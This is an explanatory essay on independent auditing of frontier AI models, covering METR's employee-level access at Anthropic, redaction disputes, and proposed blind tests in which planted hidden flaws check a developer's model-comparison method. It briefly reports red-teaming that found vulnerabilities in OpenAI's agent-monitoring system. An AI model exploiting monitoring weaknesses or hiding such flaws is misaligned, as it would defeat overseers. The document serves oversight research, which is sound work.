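In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the withheld information.

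An auditor who isn't given the models' architecture would find it hard to choose a layer for a crosscoder or interpret a change in a weight matrix, which could make an independent comparison of internals difficult. METR could ask Anthropic's researchers to run the comparison and explain the results, but METR would then depend partly on their choices.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

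Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts quoted in the NDTV report consider this a threat to independence.

Anthropic says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and a company could keep a pledge worded this way by hiring an auditor who sees only the model's outputs. The EU's code of practice waives outside evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model, so outsiders have the least access when the developer relies most on comparison with an earlier model.

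Giving outsiders access has already led to the discovery of problems that developers had missed. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search for security incidents had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. A similar team could test a developer's comparison method by trying to hide a planted change from it.

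Even when auditors have extensive access, the public may not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, which sounds broader than the narrowly defined redactions it had announced three weeks earlier. METR was allowed to disclose that important evidence was missing, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

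The redactions matter more because METR thought much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. A list of internal differences also has several plausible interpretations, and a reader who sees only one auditor's verdict cannot judge between them.

### Why developers withhold access, and possible compromises

Developers have good reasons not to give weights to everyone who asks. Anyone who obtains them can remove the model's refusals and use it without safeguards, and a competitor could use them without paying for the training. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, including details of computing power and training. It said the redactions in METR's November assessment protected confidential information that could speed up other developers.

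A comparison is especially likely to reveal how a developer trained its model. In the experiments on narrow fine-tuning, an AI agent could often infer the general purpose of the training from differences in activations. An auditor needs to know what training changed, but a competitor could use the same differences to work out the developer's training methods.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and it would be easier to tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. She also sees an advantage in competitors copying methods for keeping AI under control from each other's reports. She accepts that there are limits, and her own team did not publish its prompts or code.

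She also argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. The claim "no worrying internal change" has the same problem. An auditor could check a more specific claim, for instance that a method found nine of ten planted flaws, or that the listed features account for 59% of the change in the model's predictions.

An auditor can do some of this checking without the developer releasing weights. The auditor could write the comparison code and choose secret prompts, and the developer could run the code on those prompts on its own computers and return only agreed results, such as the number of features above a threshold. The auditor would still need evidence that the developer had run the code on the right models, which hashes and signed records can help provide.

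The auditor could also test the method without seeing the real comparison. The developer makes ten copies of the candidate, and the auditor has a third party plant hidden flaws in five of them and fine-tune the other five on harmless data. The developer's reviewers then say which five are flawed. Guessing would pick the right five once in 252 attempts, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the method can find flaws of that kind. The third party would need to train the developer's model but could do so on the developer's premises, and the public report would need to include only the score and a description of the flaws.

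A developer that won't allow even this could publish its method and run it on a pair of open-weight models. Anyone could then repeat the comparison and measure how many planted changes it misses, but they couldn't check whether the developer applied the method as carefully to its own models.
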